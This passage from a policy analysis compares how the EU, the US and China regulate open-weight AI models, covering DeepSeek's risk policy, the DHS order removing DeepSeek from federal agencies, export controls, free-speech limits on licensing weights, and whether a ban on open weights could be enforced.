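The Commission accepts a voluntary Code of Practice as one way for providers to show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which sets conditions for publishing weights, lists nearly the same four.

| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | DeepSeek's policy (December 2026) |
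|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Offensive hacking | Cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation of people |
| Loss of control | Loss of human control over AI |

The resemblance suggests, but doesn't show, that DeepSeek took its list from the Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 already listed hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy as risks to track. The Code and DeepSeek's policy could both be based on that list, or on the research behind it. DeepSeek does have a motive to follow the Code, since its models are available in Europe. A reference to the Code in DeepSeek's policy would be stronger evidence, as would a procedure copied from the Code that other companies don't use.

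Open weights could still spread European rules in a way that hosted models don't. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter only for European customers, but a developer that publishes weights usually publishes one file for the whole world. If DeepSeek removed virus research from its training data to satisfy the Commission, a user in Indonesia would download the same model. The Commission's power to fine providers dates only from August 2026, so it is too early to say whether this will happen.

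### The United States: few rules for publishing, more for buying

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but wanted officials to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. That advice is no longer current, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's success on simulated company networks is the kind of change the NTIA wanted officials to watch for.

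The United States still has no general requirement for a license to publish model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so the state rules may not last.

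California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> is ten times the EU's, and the 70-billion-weight model above reaches about a sixteenth of it. But California's law counts the original training together with later modifications. On one reading, a small fine-tune of a model already past the threshold would itself be a frontier model, while under the EU's test the fork's maker would have no duties as a provider.

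#### DeepSeek in federal agencies

The federal government is stricter about what it buys. In July, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had, but it did not disclose the order until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

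The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That wording seems to include Perplexity's R1 1776, even though Perplexity removed the censorship and anyone can run the model on American machines. It is less clear whether the wording includes the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, or a GPT-OSS model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The GPT-OSS model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but its maker used DeepSeek to develop it.

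Most of the risks that DHS cites come from DeepSeek's own apps and servers, which collect personal information and could send government data to China. Those risks don't apply to a fork that an agency runs on its own computers. The only cited risk that does apply is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could comply by switching to Qwen, which also comes from China.

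Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If DHS counted from July 24, the date on the order, that period ended four weeks before the public learned of the order. Suppliers may therefore have had little warning. They may face restrictions similar to those in an earlier order under the same law, against the software company Acronis. That order barred contractors from supplying Acronis products under new or modified contracts with the agencies it covered, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

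The government has been more hesitant about wider penalties. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of federal agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The list ordinarily restricts what companies may export to a listed firm. Adding DeepSeek would affect its access to American technology more directly than anyone's use of its published weights.

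### Export controls and free speech

American export rules generally don't cover published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's hosted models. This was a debatable use of export law, since foreign customers received the models' answers but never their weights. The requirement worked because Anthropic could switch the models off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are developers who have not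 yet published their models and the supply of advanced processors.

A rule requiring permission to publish weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also learn from weights, for example by searching a model for signs of political censorship. But nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers as a message, and most people who download them want a working tool. Courts have also allowed the government to regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

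In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court set out protections of this kind for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban and carry the burden of proof. An AI regulator could work under similar rules but would need more time to decide, because testing a model for biological risks takes longer than watching a film.

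A ban on downloading Chinese models would raise another problem, because Americans may have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, also from 1965, the Court struck down a law that withheld Communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the recipient asked for it in writing. If weights are speech, people who want Qwen could claim a similar right. The government could more easily defend a narrow rule about malware or weapons than one based on a model's nationality.

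### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to encourage American companies to release open-weight models without forcing them to. The leading American companies want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft or distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

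A regular release schedule would be the most useful commitment. American companies now release open-weight models when it suits them, so a builder who chooses GPT-OSS can't know whether it will have a successor. Most of a model maker's lasting influence comes from future releases. A company that promised one every year would be a safer choice for builders than one that released a model once and stopped.

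The proposal has two weaknesses. A company that earns more from keeping its models closed could forgo the safe harbour. Another could meet a loose definition of "capable" with a model that few people want. A strict definition would solve the second problem but put pressure on the evaluators, because a failed test would delay a release that builders, hosts and politicians were expecting. The evaluators would need the power to cancel a release without the company losing its antitrust protection. Otherwise the company would have a legal reason to want a dangerous model to pass.

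### China controls services at home and technology abroad

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. Many providers must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. They must also keep their services from producing banned political content. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A technical standard from February 2024 called for providers that build on someone else's model to use a registered one, so a fork's legal position in China could depend on whether its base model is registered.

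These rules do not cover a fork used only in Brazil. The fork may still carry the political refusals that the Chinese developer trained into the base model for use in China, but no Chinese regulation requires the fork's maker to keep them.

On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and require licences to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data among the exports to be banned.

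The draft is lenient toward open releases. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, excludes technology that developers have already open-sourced or published in research papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but that future open releases would get automatic licences. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds that threshold, as does K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot puts in the 3-trillion class, according to ChinaTechNews.

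The way a foreign customer gets a restricted model would therefore matter a great deal.

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted Chinese model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| As a small version on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
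| As a private installation in the customer's data centre | Export that needs a licence |
| As newly published open weights | Export with an automatic licence |

A developer would still have to apply for an automatic licence, which would give officials advance notice and a point at which they could later start to refuse. The licence would not help a developer whose technology was on the banned list. It is hard to say whether a general model that can also write malware belongs on that list. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is good at attacking software, although Moonshot did not build it for that purpose. If officials counted it as malware technology, Moonshot could not publish it.

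The exemption for earlier releases also gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, while the rules were still a draft. Exporters of the listed technologies must already register with the Commerce Ministry first, including when they license technology for use abroad. Public comments closed on November 15. ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry promising to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

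The draft offers the same easy licences for technology that companies export while helping to write international standards. Beijing evidently means to negotiate for formal standards rather than rely on popular models to produce them.

### Could a government enforce a ban?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. Such a ban could mean several things, and the answer depends on whom it is meant to stop.

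A government could probably stop its own leading developers from publishing model weights. Few companies can train a frontier model, officials know who they are, and each has offices, bank accounts and executives under the government's jurisdiction. But a national ban would not stop foreign developers, such as Moonshot in China if the ban were American, or Mistral in France if it were Chinese.

Blocking foreign models is much harder. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 is about 1,400 GB, which takes a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. A 5 GB version of a small model takes 40 seconds. The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, but people could still get them from China's ModelScope or from one another. Travellers could also bring them in on hard drives, and customs officers would have no reason to stop them.

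Large companies would mostly obey the rules. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor told congressional investigators which Chinese models they used. A government can also require suppliers to declare their base models, with penalties for false statements, which is cheaper than inspecting their software. Federal contractors have a strong reason to answer honestly because they could lose their contracts.

Even honest suppliers may not know which models are behind their products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies products from other companies as a major tracking problem for the DeepSeek order. An agency might buy a document search tool from a firm that uses a coding assistant built on a renamed fork. An inspector with the weights of both the fork and the original model could usually recognise a lightly fine-tuned copy, since most of the numbers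 would be almost the same, but one who could only send questions to the finished product would have to guess from its answers.

A ban would therefore mainly reduce ordinary business use, which helps if the aim is to limit a rival's market share or protect government data. As Amodei argued, it would do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal can ignore the ban or run the model on rented processors in a country without one.
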